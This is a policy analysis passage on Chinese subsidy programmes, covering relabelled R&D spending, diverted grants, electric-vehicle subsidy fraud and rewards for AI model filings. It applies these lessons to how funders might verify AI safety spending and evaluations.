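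These costs fell sharply at the threshold, by 0.8% of sales for large firms, 1.3% for medium-sized firms and 1.4% for small ones. For a large firm that had to report 3%, the drop equals about a quarter of the required research. Costs did not fall at the thresholds that applied only to firms of other sizes. The researchers did not find that firms were understating their sales or shifting costs from outside the administrative category. Inventing purchases would have been risky, because under China's value-added tax the tax authority also has the supplier's invoices.

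A drop in office costs can have an innocent explanation. A firm may have done research for years without recording it as such until a tax cut gave it a reason to, or it may have trimmed its office budget to pay for engineers. Chen and colleagues reran their estimates assuming that a quarter of the drop was innocent, and the results hardly changed. That is somewhat reassuring, but they chose the figure of a quarter, and the true share can't be determined from the tax returns.

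Firms also chose whether to join the programme, so the drop does not directly measure what the tax cut caused. For that, Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm chooses its real research and the fraction $\delta$ of its reported research that it relabels. Relabelling has an expected cost, from the chance of detection and punishment, which for each yuan of reported research is proportional to

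$$h(\delta) = \frac{e^{\eta\delta} - 1}{\eta}.$$

They fitted the model to large firms, which do more than 80% of the research, and estimated $\eta$ at about 6.8. At that value, a firm can easily exaggerate a little, but the cost of relabelling one more yuan roughly doubles by the time the firm has relabelled a tenth of its reported research, and is about 30 times its starting level at one half.

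On average, 24.2% of the research spending that participating firms reported was other spending relabelled as research. A tenth of the firms had relabelled shares below 4.3%, and another tenth had shares above 42.3%. Firms with poor technical opportunities relabelled more, because real research would have gained them less.

The 24.2% is a share of all reported research, including what the firms would have done anyway, so the relabelled share of the increase must be larger. Chen and colleagues also estimate that the median participating firm raised its real research by 16.4%. If such a firm reports 100 yuan of research, about 76 are real, and it would have spent about 65 without the programme. Its reported research has risen by 35 yuan, of which 24, or roughly 70%, are relabelled. This is a rough calculation because it mixes an average with a median, but it suggests that most of the increase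 in these firms' reported research was relabelled spending.

The remaining 30% did raise firms' productivity (their output from given inputs). In the model, doubling real research raises productivity by 9%, so the median participating firm gained a little over 1%. An official who took the reported figures at face value would compare that gain with a reported rise of more than 50% in research and conclude that Chinese research was only about a third as productive as it really was.

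### Whether the threshold was a mistake

A common alternative to a threshold is a tax credit, which pays a fixed share of every extra yuan of research. Chen and colleagues compared InnoCom with an American-style credit of 20% on research above a firm's usual level, measuring the tax lost for each unit of extra real research. If firms relabel nothing under the credit, the figure is about 0.15, against 2.5 for InnoCom. If they relabel 24% of what they report, the credit's figure rises to 4.13, because a small credit prompts little new research and the state also pays for the relabelled costs. The two schemes are equal on this measure when relabelling under the credit is about 14%.

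The argument for the threshold is that it limits how many firms the tax authority has to watch. InnoCom firms apply in advance and undergo a special audit, whereas any firm that did research could claim a credit. That seems plausible, but the model does not show how much spending firms would relabel as research under a Chinese credit, because the researchers chose that figure to see what would follow.

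In the simulations, a more generous scheme works less well because a bigger tax cut or a lower threshold attracts less productive firms with fewer good projects. With the threshold at 6%, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raises the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

In Chen and colleagues' model, InnoCom lowers welfare by 0.14% if research has no spillovers, almost entirely because of the costs of certification and relabelling. The programme breaks even if a doubling of research by every research firm raises each firm's productivity by a further 6.9% through spillovers. Other studies put that figure near 20%, which would turn the loss into a welfare gain of 0.27%. This result is more favourable than Wei and colleagues' assessment of the same programme, but the model has no patents and so omits the harm done by the patent rule.

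### Grants spent on something else

Direct grants raise a different problem, because the firm already has the money. A firm with a grant of 2 million yuan and 5 million of its own cannot say which yuan paid for which laboratory, and neither can an auditor. Boeing and Peters (2024), in *The Misuse of China's R&D Subsidies*, found a way around this. A firm that spends its grant elsewhere risks punishment, and a firm that spends its own money elsewhere does not. So a firm that does any research should pay for it out of the grant first. If its total research comes to less than the grant, at least the difference went somewhere else. In symbols, for a grant $s$ and total research $r$, the diverted amount is

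$$m = \max(s - r,\ 0).$$

Under this test, a firm that receives 2 million yuan and reports spending 0.5 million on research has diverted 1.5 million. The test is lenient, because a firm that reports spending the full 2 million passes even if it spent the money on a project other than the one it described, would have done the research without the grant, or never put in the matching funds that most Chinese programmes require.

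Boeing and Peters applied the test to 2,317 companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2001 and 2011. They sorted 85,480 subsidy payments from company accounts into research grants and other support, mostly by keyword, and found 25 errors when they rechecked a random 1,000. By their measure, 42% of recipients diverted grants, and the diverted money was 53% of all grant money. Firms that diverted anything diverted 96% of their grants on average. Boeing and Peters attribute this to the minimum size of research projects, since a firm with no project worth starting has no use for even part of a grant.

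The share of recipients that diverted money fell from 81% in 2001 to 18% in 2011. The 42% figure pools all the years, and more than half of the grants in the sample went out in the last two, when diversion was least common. Most of the fall came after 2006, when the government toughened its penalties. Before then, a firm caught misusing a grant could expect official criticism and the end of its funding. From the autumn of 2006 it also faced a public notice, a three-year ban from national research programmes and, if it had committed a crime, prosecution.

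Firms that had done research before were much less likely to divert a grant. Profitable firms diverted somewhat less, as did firms with mutual funds among their shareholders, probably because outside investors watch the accounts. About 29% of recipients that made machinery and instruments diverted grants, compared with 81% in real estate. Firms in the richer coastal provinces generally diverted less, and those in provinces with more corruption cases diverted more. Very small and very large grants were the most likely to be diverted. A firm that had diverted a grant one year was more likely than others to receive another the next year, and to divert that one too.

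### What the grants achieved, and where the rest went

Boeing and Peters measured the effect of grants on research by comparing firms that received them with firms that never did. They weighted the second group to match the first in size, age, patents, past research and other traits, and followed each firm from the year before the grant to the year after. Grants raised the logarithm of research spending by 0.943 on average. Among firms that spent their grants on research, the increase was 2.285, about 2.4 times as large.

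The second number comes from dividing the first by 0.413, the estimated share of recipients that used the money properly:

$$\frac{0.943}{0.413} \approx 2.28.$$

The reasoning is that diverted grants produced no extra research, so the whole average effect must have come from the other 41%. Boeing and Peters checked this by looking at the diverting firms alone and found no significant rise in their research. But the 2.4 is one divided by the share of firms that complied, so miscounting the firms that diverted money would also make the 2.4 wrong.

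If a grant covers half of a project and the firm keeps up its own spending, total research spending doubles, which is an effect of 0.693 (the logarithm of 2). A larger effect, such as 0.943, suggests that the grant drew in extra private money. The average effect for all recipients is above 0.693, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that grants replaced some of the firms' own spending, and Boeing and Peters describe the effect as partial replacement. They can rule out such replacement for firms that complied.

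This measure is less reliable than it looks, because most firms started with no research spending and zero has no logarithm, so Boeing and Peters added one yuan to every figure. A firm that goes from nothing to one million yuan of research then scores 13.8, while a firm that doubles its research from 10 million to 20 million scores 0.69. An average of 0.943 could arise if seven recipients in a hundred began to report a million yuan of research and the other 93 changed nothing. The evidence that properly used grants did more than grants as a whole is fairly strong, but the claim about how much private money they drew in is weaker.

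Small grants worked better than large ones, and grants to state-owned firms had no detectable effect even when the firms complied. Grants did not raise productivity, either in the short run or over four years.

At least some of the diverted money stayed in the firms. Compared with similar firms that received nothing, firms that diverted grants had about 15% more buildings and equipment in the short run. Their sales also grew, but their research and patents did not. Boeing and Peters regard this as a second-best outcome for the public, since the money at least paid for some production and jobs.

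### What could make honest spending look diverted

A firm that receives a three-year grant in December and starts work in January can appear to have diverted the money, because its grant exceeds its research spending in the first year. Earlier studies of research grants usually treated cases where grants exceeded research spending as accounting noise, and in one study they made up as much as 20% of the observations. Boeing and Peters tried several corrections. When they spread each grant over three years, the share of firms diverting money stayed close to 42%. When they excused every firm whose total research spending over the whole period covered its total grants, the share fell to about 20%. They treat this as a lower bound, since it would also excuse a firm that diverted a grant in 2005 and did plenty of research in 2010. Under this stricter measure, complying firms still showed about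 twice the average effect.

Missing records are a bigger worry. A firm that did research but never reported it separately would appear to have diverted its whole grant, which would produce the all-or-nothing pattern as easily as indivisible projects would. Boeing and Peters tested for this by checking whether the diverting firms filed more patents than their reported research would predict, and found that they did not. But the estimates leave room for about a quarter more patents, so the test could have missed a modest amount of unreported research. Only 15% of the firms reported any research in 2001, so the 81% for that year deserves less confidence than the figures for later years.

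Some firms may also have recorded a grant in full after paying part of it to a middleman or an official. Halving every grant to allow for this still left around 40% of recipients short.

Relabelling, by contrast, makes the measure understate diversion. A firm can spend a grant of 2 million yuan on a warehouse, rename 2 million yuan of office salaries as research, and pass the test. Boeing and Peters argue that their measure is, if anything, too low, and relabelling is a good reason to agree, at least for the later years. The share of firms that reported research rose from 17% in 2006 to 63% in 2011. InnoCom's new rules and a simpler tax deduction for research, open to every firm, took effect in the middle of that period, and both gave firms a reason to declare more. The fall in measured diversion after 2006 may come partly from tougher penalties and partly from relabelling.

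### How far the results carry over

The data in both studies end in 2011. The incentive that Chen and colleagues studied remains, since the tax rates and two of the three ratios are unchanged. The threshold for small firms has fallen from 6% to 5%, and in their simulations this kind of change brings in weaker firms. Some local governments add cash. Shanghai's Yangpu district (2026) offers high-technology firms 200,000 yuan for a first certificate and 50,000 for a renewal.

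Checks on declared research spending have changed less than one might hope. Under the programme's official *Working Guidelines*, the applicant chooses the accounting or tax firm that certifies its spending. A plan by Yunnan province's science department for simplifying applications has the tax bureau verify each applicant's three-year ratio against its tax return. That should catch a firm that gives different figures to different offices, but it would not catch one that relabelled the same salaries as research on every form.

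Newer schemes also set minimums for declared spending. From April 2026, a small firm must have spent at least 12 million yuan on research over two years to qualify as a "little giant", a title the industry ministry gives to specialised manufacturers and suppliers, according to a report on the new rules by the news site Huanqiu. A firm that has spent 11.9 million yuan has the same incentive as an InnoCom applicant to relabel office expenses as research.

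Diversion is harder to project. By 2011 the rate was 18% and falling, so 42% would be a poor guess for grants today. But listed companies publish audited accounts, and they received only about a tenth of the research grants that went to large and medium-sized firms. Unlisted firms face less scrutiny and may well have diverted more.

### Safety spending in AI companies

An AI company could pass off other spending as safety work more easily than a Chinese manufacturer could pass off other spending as research. An auditor who sees a travel receipt can refuse to count it as research. But suppose a team uses the same engineers, computers and experiments to train a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions more reliably. The company could record the cost under safety or under product development without saying anything false.

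In an invented example, a lab spends $500 million a year on developing models. Of this, $10 million pays for safety work with no commercial use, and $90 million pays for work that makes the model both safer and more useful. A government then offers a tax cut to any lab that spends 10% of its development budget on safety. The lab needs $50 million to qualify, so it classes $40 million of the mixed work as safety and collects the tax cut without changing any experiments. It could justify all $50 million as safety spending, whereas InnoCom firms risked a penalty that grew quickly with the amount they relabelled.

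The methods used to detect misreporting by Chinese firms would not work well for AI safety subsidies either. Chen and colleagues had standard tax returns from hundreds of thousands of firms, so they could see costs move from one line to another. Doing the same for AI safety would require a standard line for safety spending, and too few companies train advanced models for bunching to stand out. Almost any lab would pass the test that Boeing and Peters used. A lab that can honestly declare $100 million of safety spending could take a $20 million safety grant, spend all of it on something else, and still report safety spending five times the size of the grant.

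Diverting AI safety grants could also do more damage than diverting research grants did in China. Chinese firms that diverted research grants bought buildings and machinery, and the public got some jobs and output in return. An AI company that diverted a safety grant might buy computing power and finish a more capable model sooner. If that model were more dangerous, the subsidy would have increased the risk to the public.

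A funder could pay only for safety research with no commercial use. This would make relabelling much harder, but it would also exclude training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which probably prevents some harm. Another option is to favour spending that a second party also records. China's value-added tax made invented purchases risky because the supplier kept a record too. An outside testing company would similarly have a record of the fees a lab paid it, whereas the only evidence of the hours a lab's own engineers spend on safety comes from the lab.

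## Paying per product sold: electric vehicle subsidies in China

From 2009 until the end of 2022, China's central government paid a subsidy for each electric vehicle sold, whether a battery car or a plug-in hybrid, which also has a petrol engine. The programme helped to create an industry that now exports cars around the world, but several bus makers collected hundreds of millions of yuan for vehicles they had not finished building. They did so even though vehicles should be harder to fake than research spending, since an inspector can check that a car has a battery, while a research budget exists only in a company's accounts.

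### Who got the money, and on what evidence

The first subsidies, in 2009, were for public transport and institutional buyers. Wang and Xing (2025) describe the later subsidies in *Subsidizing Industry Growth in a Market with Lemons*. From 2010 to 2012 the central government paid 3,000 yuan for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of battery in a car, up to 60,000 yuan. A 20 kWh battery reached the maximum, so makers received nothing extra for a bigger one. From 2013 the payment rose in steps with driving range, the distance a car covers on one charge. The scheme began in 13 pilot cities, reached 88 by 2014 and covered the whole country in 2016.

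The table shows the central government's subsidy, in yuan, for battery cars of different ranges. It applies the yearly schedules compiled in *Attribute-based Subsidies and Market Power* (Barwick, Kwon and Li, 2024).

| Car's range | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km | 35,000 | 31,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 km | 35,000 | 31,500 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 160 km | 50,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 36,000 | 15,000 |
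| 260 km | 60,000 | 54,000 | 55,000 | 44,000 | 34,000 |
| 410 km | 60,000 | 54,000 | 55,000 | 44,000 | 50,000 |

Many cities paid a further subsidy of up to the same amount, and the two together covered 30% to 60% of a car's price. Buyers paid the reduced price, and manufacturers claimed the subsidy from the government, which reimbursed them later.

Electric buses qualified for much larger subsidies than electric cars. The Chinese government's schedule for 2016, *2016年新能源汽车推广应用补助标准* (2015), offered up to 500,000 yuan for a battery bus 10 to 12 metres long. Buses up to six metres long qualified for 20% of that rate, and those between six and eight metres for 50%. A top-rated bus exactly six metres long therefore qualified for 100,000 yuan, and one a centimetre longer for 250,000. Shenzhen matched these amounts for battery buses, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's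 *2016年新能源汽车推广应用深圳市财政补助标准*, so the extra centimetre could raise the combined subsidy by 300,000 yuan.

Agencies chosen by the government tested each model's range, and the industry ministry published the results, so makers did not report their own range figures. But the agencies tested only the design. The makers themselves supplied the certificates and registration records to show how many vehicles of that design they had built and sold.

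### Vehicles that existed on paper

In early 2016 the finance ministry began inspecting about 90 manufacturers that had claimed subsidies for some 401,000 vehicles, according to Xu (2016) in *China's Government*. That September it named five of them, mostly bus makers, as violators. *China Punishes 5 Auto Firms for Green Car Subsidy Violations* (Reuters, in Fortune, 2016) reports that Suzhou Gemsea had fabricated almost its entire electric vehicle business, including sales and manufacturing certificates, and that the other four had claimed subsidies for unfinished vehicles. The five had obtained 1.01 billion yuan in 2015 for 3,547 unfinished or unsold vehicles, according to China Daily's *Top 10 game-changing auto industry events in 2016* (2017). That is about 285,000 yuan per vehicle, or five times the maximum subsidy for a battery car that year.

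The largest case was Suzhou King Long. It registered 1,683 unfinished vehicles for the road before the end of 2015, which let it include them in that year's subsidy claim. Zhang (2016) reports in *苏州金龙新能源车骗补5.19亿元"称冠"被罚8亿* (Beijing Youth Daily) that the ministry took back 519 million yuan and fined the company another 259 million. Another manufacturer, Gemsea, lost its production licence.

Other firms built the vehicles but fell short of the approved design. Lifan, a car maker in Chongqing, claimed subsidies for 1,353 cars with fewer battery cells than declared and 1,328 with cells from a different supplier. Some cars had both faults, so 2,395 broke the rules in total, and 114 million yuan was at stake. Hengtong, a bus maker in the same city, fitted 1,176 vehicles with smaller batteries than declared. Government testers had no way to catch this, because the model they tested may well have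 performed as stated.

Researchers at the China Automotive Technology and Research Center told Zhang that battery serial numbers were not firmly linked to vehicle frame numbers, so a firm could cheat more cheaply by claiming for one vehicle, moving its battery to the next and claiming again. A maker could also sell complete vehicles to a company it controlled and leave them in a car park, since a registration record does not show whether the buyer wanted the vehicle. *Alternative energy vehicle companies cheated subsidies for a total of RMB 1.67b* (Wang, 2017) summarises a national audit office report that found unused vehicles and charging posts.

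By Zhang's count, 72 of 93 makers had broken some rule, including state-owned giants such as FAW and Dongfeng. That figure covers both forged buses and mismatched battery cells, so it is better evidence of how loosely the ministries checked claims than of how many firms meant to steal.

### Cars built for the payment table

Honest makers also responded to the payment table by designing cars to reach its thresholds. Qian (2018) found that the ranges of electric cars sold in 19 cities from 2010 to 2015 bunched just above the thresholds, especially at 150 km. Barwick and colleagues found the same pattern from 2015 to 2018. When the ministries added thresholds at 300 and 400 km in 2018, ranges began to bunch there too.

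We can use their estimates to calculate what a maker gained from extra range. In 2016, a car with a range of 140 km earned a subsidy of 25,000 yuan, and one with a range of 150 km earned 45,000. One more kWh of battery adds about 6.2 km, so a company could gain the extra 10 km by adding roughly 1.6 kWh, for about 4,700 yuan at that year's estimated price. Alternatively, it could take about 94 kg out of the car. Lighter cars are cheaper to build, so this would save the company around 10,700 yuan and still earn the extra 20,000.

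Barwick and colleagues found that makers enlarged batteries and, quite often, shrank the rest of the car. Buyers dislike small, light cars, partly because they feel less safe, so some of the measured gain in range made cars worse in ways the payment table did not measure. This is the distortion in Baker's model, except that here most of the effort went into something real, since a car that passed the range test at 151 km could travel that far under test conditions.

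To estimate the effect of the thresholds, Barwick and colleagues built a model of the Chinese car market in which firms choose prices, battery sizes and weights. In the model, they replaced the 2017 steps with a subsidy of 24,704 yuan per car plus 70 yuan per kilometre of range, which cost the government the same 6.33 billion yuan in the 40 cities they studied. The bunching disappeared, and social welfare (the gains to buyers and firms, less the cost of pollution) rose by 135 million yuan a year, about 2% of the budget.

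Paying the same amount for every electric car would have been 97 million yuan a year worse than the stepped payments, so tying payment to a tested feature was worth doing even with badly placed thresholds. The best design in the model paid by battery capacity and beat the flat payment by 448 million. Buyers like large cars, and paying for capacity does not push makers to shrink them.

### How the ministries changed the rules

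The ministries first cut the central subsidy by 20%, starting in 2017, and limited local top-ups to half the central payment, according to the IEA's *Subsidy scheme and product technology requirement for promotion of new energy vehicles*. A car with a 260 km range could have qualified for 115,000 yuan in Shenzhen in 2016, but for at most 66,000 yuan anywhere in China in 2017.

They also made payment depend on use. Vehicles sold to companies, bus operators and other non-private buyers had to travel 30,000 km before the manufacturer could claim the subsidy, and manufacturers had to send operating data from their vehicles to a monitoring system. In 2018 the ministries lowered the distance to 20,000 km and paid part of the money at registration, because manufacturers had been covering the amount themselves while they waited.

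Drivers can run up kilometres for no purpose. A small Audi in the industry ministry's 2019 catalogue of eligible models uses 13.9 kWh per 100 km, so driving it 30,000 km would take about 4,200 kWh of electricity and, at 60 km an hour, 500 hours. A firm that stood to collect 300,000 yuan for a bus could afford to have someone drive it that far. But the firm would have to own a finished bus with a working battery, which rules out Gemsea's method and makes battery swapping very slow.

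The rule's effect on fraud is hard to measure, but it left a record that officials could check years later. In 2025 the industry ministry published a review of claims for 2016 to 2020. It found that 21,725 vehicles should not have received subsidies, which totalled 864.9 million yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Chery, BYD may have to repay subsidies after audit finds irregularities*. Chery made 7,663 of these vehicles and BYD made 4,973. KrASIA's *BYD, Chery flagged in EV subsidy audit* reports that the review covered more than 75,000 vehicles and rejected some for reasons that included missing operating data and too few kilometres driven.

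Up to 29% of the vehicles in that review therefore failed. When experts examined one batch of claims for 2016, they approved 57,494 of 57,816 vehicles, or 99.4%, according to Daisy, in *Yutong, Zhongtong, Ankai take up half of RMB 16.8 billion*. The two groups differ, since claims still open after five years are probably the difficult ones. A rejected claim also doesn't prove fraud. Chery denied impropriety and said it had told the authorities that receipts were missing for cars sold more than five years earlier (CarSifu's *Chery denies improper subsidy claims on eco-friendly cars* (2025)). A rule that requires proof of use will also reject some cars whose owners drove them but lost the paperwork.

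The government recovered some money. In 2023 the Chongqing Finance Bureau told two vehicle makers, Qingling and SAIC Hongyan, to return funds by the following January because their advances had exceeded what they turned out to be owed (*重庆市财政局关于提前下达2024年节能减排中央补助资金预算的通知*, 2023). The checks also delayed payments to honest firms. The 2022 national budget still included about 10 billion yuan for vehicles from 2016 to 2018 (Monika, *China to allocate 38.5 billion yuan worth of NEV subsidies in 2022*, 2021).

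The technical requirements rose nearly every year. The minimum range went from 80 km to 100 km in 2016 and 150 km in 2018. From 2017 a battery car also needed at least 90 watt-hours per kilogram of battery, and one above 120 received a 10% larger subsidy. The ministries raised the density minimum to 105 in 2018, and in 2019 they raised both minimums, to 250 km and 125 watt-hours. The 2019 catalogue lists that small Audi with a range of 265 km and a Volkswagen with 270 km, both at exactly 125.00 watt-hours per kilogram. (The same joint venture made both cars and may have used the same battery, so the two matches may not be independent.) Makers kept designing to the specification, but the average range of electric models on sale rose from 153 km in 2015 to 248 km in 2018, according to Wang and Xing.

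Higher minimums may also have kept out bad manufacturers. Wang and Xing used owners' reviews and complaint records to identify nine "lemon" firms among 57, and estimated that more than half of the nine entered the market because of the subsidy. Price-sensitive buyers chose the cheapest cars, which were often the worst. In simulations, paying more for long range and less for just meeting the minimum kept out many of these firms, because manufacturers that could not build reliable cars usually could not build long-range ones either.

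The subsidy did not end as planned. In March 2019 the finance ministry halved the payment for cars with more than 400 km of range to 25,000 yuan, as TechNode's *China Scales Back Electric-Car Subsidies to Spur Innovation* (2019) reported. Sales then fell, the pandemic followed, and the government kept paying until the end of 2022. Some cities brought back purchase subsidies in 2023, according to Zhang, Burke and Wang (2024).

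### What the money bought

Sales of electric vehicles in China rose from about 5,000 in 2011 to more than a million in 2019, according to MacroPolo's *Electrifying* (2020). Battery prices were also falling, cities were installing chargers, and some cities restricted petrol cars, so the growth alone does not show how much the subsidy increased sales.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Government in the Market for Electric Vehicles*, tried to separate these causes using sales in 150 cities from 2015 to 2018. They compared neighbouring cities, where local subsidies changed abruptly at the border but incomes and tastes probably did not. They also compared cars just above and just below the range thresholds for higher payments. A car with a 151 km range is hardly better than one with 149 km, so if it sells far more, the lower price is probably why. They concluded that central and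 local subsidies accounted for more than half of the electric vehicles sold.

Two other estimates are similar. *The Impact of Subsidies and Market Dynamics on China's EV Industry* (Xing, 2025) puts the share of sales that depended on the subsidy at 49%. Wang and Xing estimate that the subsidy raised sales by 83.5%, which means about 45% of sales depended on it. Barwick and colleagues estimate a larger effect, with removal of the central subsidy alone cutting 2017 sales by 70.9%. Their estimate is larger partly because their model lets carmakers redesign their cars when the subsidy ends.

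If the true share is about half, the subsidy caused about half of the sales it paid for. The government paid for every eligible car, so a subsidy of 45,000 yuan per car cost about 90,000 yuan for each additional sale. Li and colleagues found that money spent on charging stations produced about four times as many extra sales as the same amount spent on subsidies, and that giving electric cars a distinctive green number plate, which cost almost nothing, raised sales by 18%.

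Larger sales also made batteries cheaper. Battery costs fell by nearly 90% between 2010 and 2020, according to a University of Chicago summary of *Drive Down the Cost*, a study of the global battery industry by Barwick, Kwon and colleagues. The study separates learning by doing, the savings from production experience, from general technical progress, economies of scale and cheaper materials. It finds that costs fall by 9.2% each time experience doubles. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in experience would cut costs by about 62%, so learning explains a good part of the fall but not all of it. In the study's simulations, subsidies alone raised global sales by 29.9%, while subsidies and learning together raised them by 170%.

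Chinese companies gained a large share of this business partly because the government favoured them. Imported cars did not qualify for the subsidy, and a domestic content rule encouraged carmakers to use Chinese batteries. According to Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, the rule helped BYD and CATL expand quickly and cut costs faster than Panasonic or Samsung. Chinese consumers and foreign suppliers bore the cost, and Barwick and colleagues estimate that the rule would have harmed China overall if the government had introduced it five years later.

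By 2024 China accounted for more than 40% of the world's electric vehicle exports, according to Xing. It is less clear whether the subsidy was worth the money. Wang and Xing put the benefits at 55.7 billion yuan and the spending at 56.7 billion. In their model, a 30% smaller subsidy would have produced a net gain of 7.4 billion yuan, because it would have attracted fewer lemons and wasted less on cars that buyers did not value. Their data end in 2018, before most of the export growth, so their estimate may understate the long-run benefit.

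### Why fraud and real cars grew together

The fraud was concentrated in sales where nobody outside the company needed the vehicle to work. A private buyer who pays 80,000 yuan for a subsidised car will complain if it has no battery. Individuals bought about 65% of the electric vehicles sold from 2015 to 2018, according to Li and colleagues. Buses went to companies and public operators, and a maker could sometimes arrange a sale without a real customer. Each bus also earned several times as much subsidy as a car. The mileage rule applied to fleet vehicles but exempted private buyers, whose spending was already some evidence that they wanted the car.

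Private buyers were a useful but slow check. Wang and Xing's lemon firms sold real cars to people who could not tell beforehand that the motor would fail or that the battery might catch fire. Owners found out later and told others, which eventually hurt good manufacturers as well as bad ones. After a fire, sales of electric cars from makers not involved fell by about 10% in that city for at least three months. Where lemons had made up a larger share of past sales, fewer people bought electric cars afterwards.

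Foreign sales are a harder test of the cars, because China's purchase subsidy did not lower the price for buyers abroad. Exports still owe something to past state support, since the firms that now sell abroad grew through subsidised sales at home. But a driver in Brazil or Norway has no reason to help a Chinese company meet the terms of a grant. By contrast, the patents that firms bought to raise their InnoCom scores had hardly any other kind of buyer.

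### What would count as kilometres driven

A funder of AI safety work would like a similar sign of use that the recipient does not control. Counting uses would not provide one, because a lab that receives money for a safety testing tool can write a script that runs it a million times overnight, or download its own software repeatedly. Bus mileage is harder to inflate this way, since driving 30,000 km takes a real bus and several weeks.

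Use by another company, on its own models and at its own expense, would be harder to fake. A developer that keeps running a subsidised test before each release after the grant has ended is a little like a foreign customer buying the car. But a car buyer suffers when the battery is bad, while a developer may prefer a lenient test because its models pass, so a useless test could become popular. For use to show that a test works, the users would need to be people who lose something when it misses a danger, such as a hospital choosing an AI system for its patients or an insurer covering the damage.

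The case for public money is strongest for exploratory research, but such research may have no users for years. Most of the people whom safety work protects never buy or run the system that might harm them. A driver stranded by a poor battery knows the same day whom to blame. With subsidised safety work, it is unclear who would notice a failure at their own expense, without being paid by the lab.

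## Paying for a safety filing: rewards to AI firms in China

Chinese local governments, which paid for patents for two decades, now pay AI firms that complete a model filing. The rewards range from 200,000 to 5 million yuan. A filing is harder to fake than a patent application because officials can test the product before they approve it. But the law requires these firms to file, so a city may be paying them for something they had to do anyway.

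### How a filing works

Rules that China issued in 2023 require firms to file generative AI services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public. Zilan Qian, who analysed more than 6,000 registry records in *China's AI Landscape*, notes that the rules do not cover systems a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. A firm whose app simply calls a model that someone else has filed needs only a lighter registration with its provincial office. By the end of October 2026 there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

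Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the procedure together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. (Bit Wise is a pseudonym.) It goes roughly like this:

1. The firm files its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. The firm tests its own model and writes a safety self-assessment. It submits this with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
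3. The firm gives the provincial regulator test accounts, and officials question the model before the public can use it. Some lawyers said the regulator hires outside agencies for this.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the firm adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. The provincial office passes the filing up to the national regulator, which publishes a filing number, as Guangzhou's official guide explains.

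Qian estimates that the process usually takes two to five months. A firm can't really fail, since it can keep adjusting the model and trying again, though some firms may have to do this for a long time. The lawyers disagreed on whether provincial officials test models themselves or only forward the documents.

### What the test asks

Since November 2025 a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set out what firms should check. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) calls it the de facto benchmark for filing. The standard's Chinese title includes the word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. The drafters used "security" in their English title, while the translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mostly chose "safety". Either way, the checks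 deal largely with unlawful or offensive content.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals such as defamation or breach of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine. None of the 31 names cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control, although "other content prohibited by laws" might cover some of these. Elsewhere the standard tells firms to check their models for hidden backdoors. Preventing defamation or dangerous medical advice does reduce harm from AI, but protecting the national image mainly serves the state.

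| Check | Questions the firm must prepare | Questions in the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last row is needed because a model that refused every question would pass the other two checks. The questions in that row must touch on subjects such as China's political system and history, so the model can't refuse everything sensitive. Borderline questions are harder to police, because a firm that writes both sets of refusal questions can leave them out. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) put 2,303 questions to language models and found that the models with high compliance achieved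 it by refusing ambiguous ones.

The firm also writes the main exam. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the firm chooses the other 870. If those are so mild that the model answers them all acceptably, it could give bad answers to nearly 18% of the required questions and still score 90%. Because the score is an average across all questions, a model that failed all 50 questions on terrorism and extremism would lose only 2.5 points.

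A firm can also pass by luck. A model that fails 11% of a 2,000-question bank should fail the test, but it will pass on about 9% of random draws of 1,000 questions. If the firm draws four samples and reports the best, its chance of passing rises to about 30%. The standard also suggests that firms use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. If a firm uses the same questions for training and for its report, the result doesn't show how the model handles questions it hasn't seen.

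Officials who set their own test questions would catch a good deal of this. A joint laboratory that opened in Guangdong in September 2025 runs a testing system with on the order of a million questions, according to Nanfang Plus's *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026). Firms use the system to check themselves, and it is also used to verify filings and to inspect models afterwards. This is better than letting firms write the test. Firms can practise on the same system that is used to check their filings, but a model that handles a million varied questions has probably learned something general. Keeping some questions back from firms would make the system better still.

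A filing also covers a model family rather than each version. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry, and Qian found that updates mostly don't appear in the registry. The standard calls for firms to reassess a model in-house after an important update. A one-off reward therefore pays for a check on the first version, though the public may be using a later one.

### What the cities pay

Dozens of cities in the five leading AI provinces offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for a filing, according to Qian. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The larger sum is about $715,000, more than the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported spending on rented computing power to train its M1 model.

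The table below gives the terms in six places. Chongqing's rules date from December 2025 and Fuzhou's measures from 2026. Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site, printed the 2024 rules of Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou. The measures from Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, leave the month and day of their start date blank, so they may be a draft. The plans for Beijing's sub-centre and Zhuhai were still open for comment in 2025.

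| Place | Payment (yuan) | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzhou | Up to 200,000 per newly filed model, 100,000 per registered one | 500,000 per firm a year |
| Chongqing | 500,000 | The firm's first filing only |
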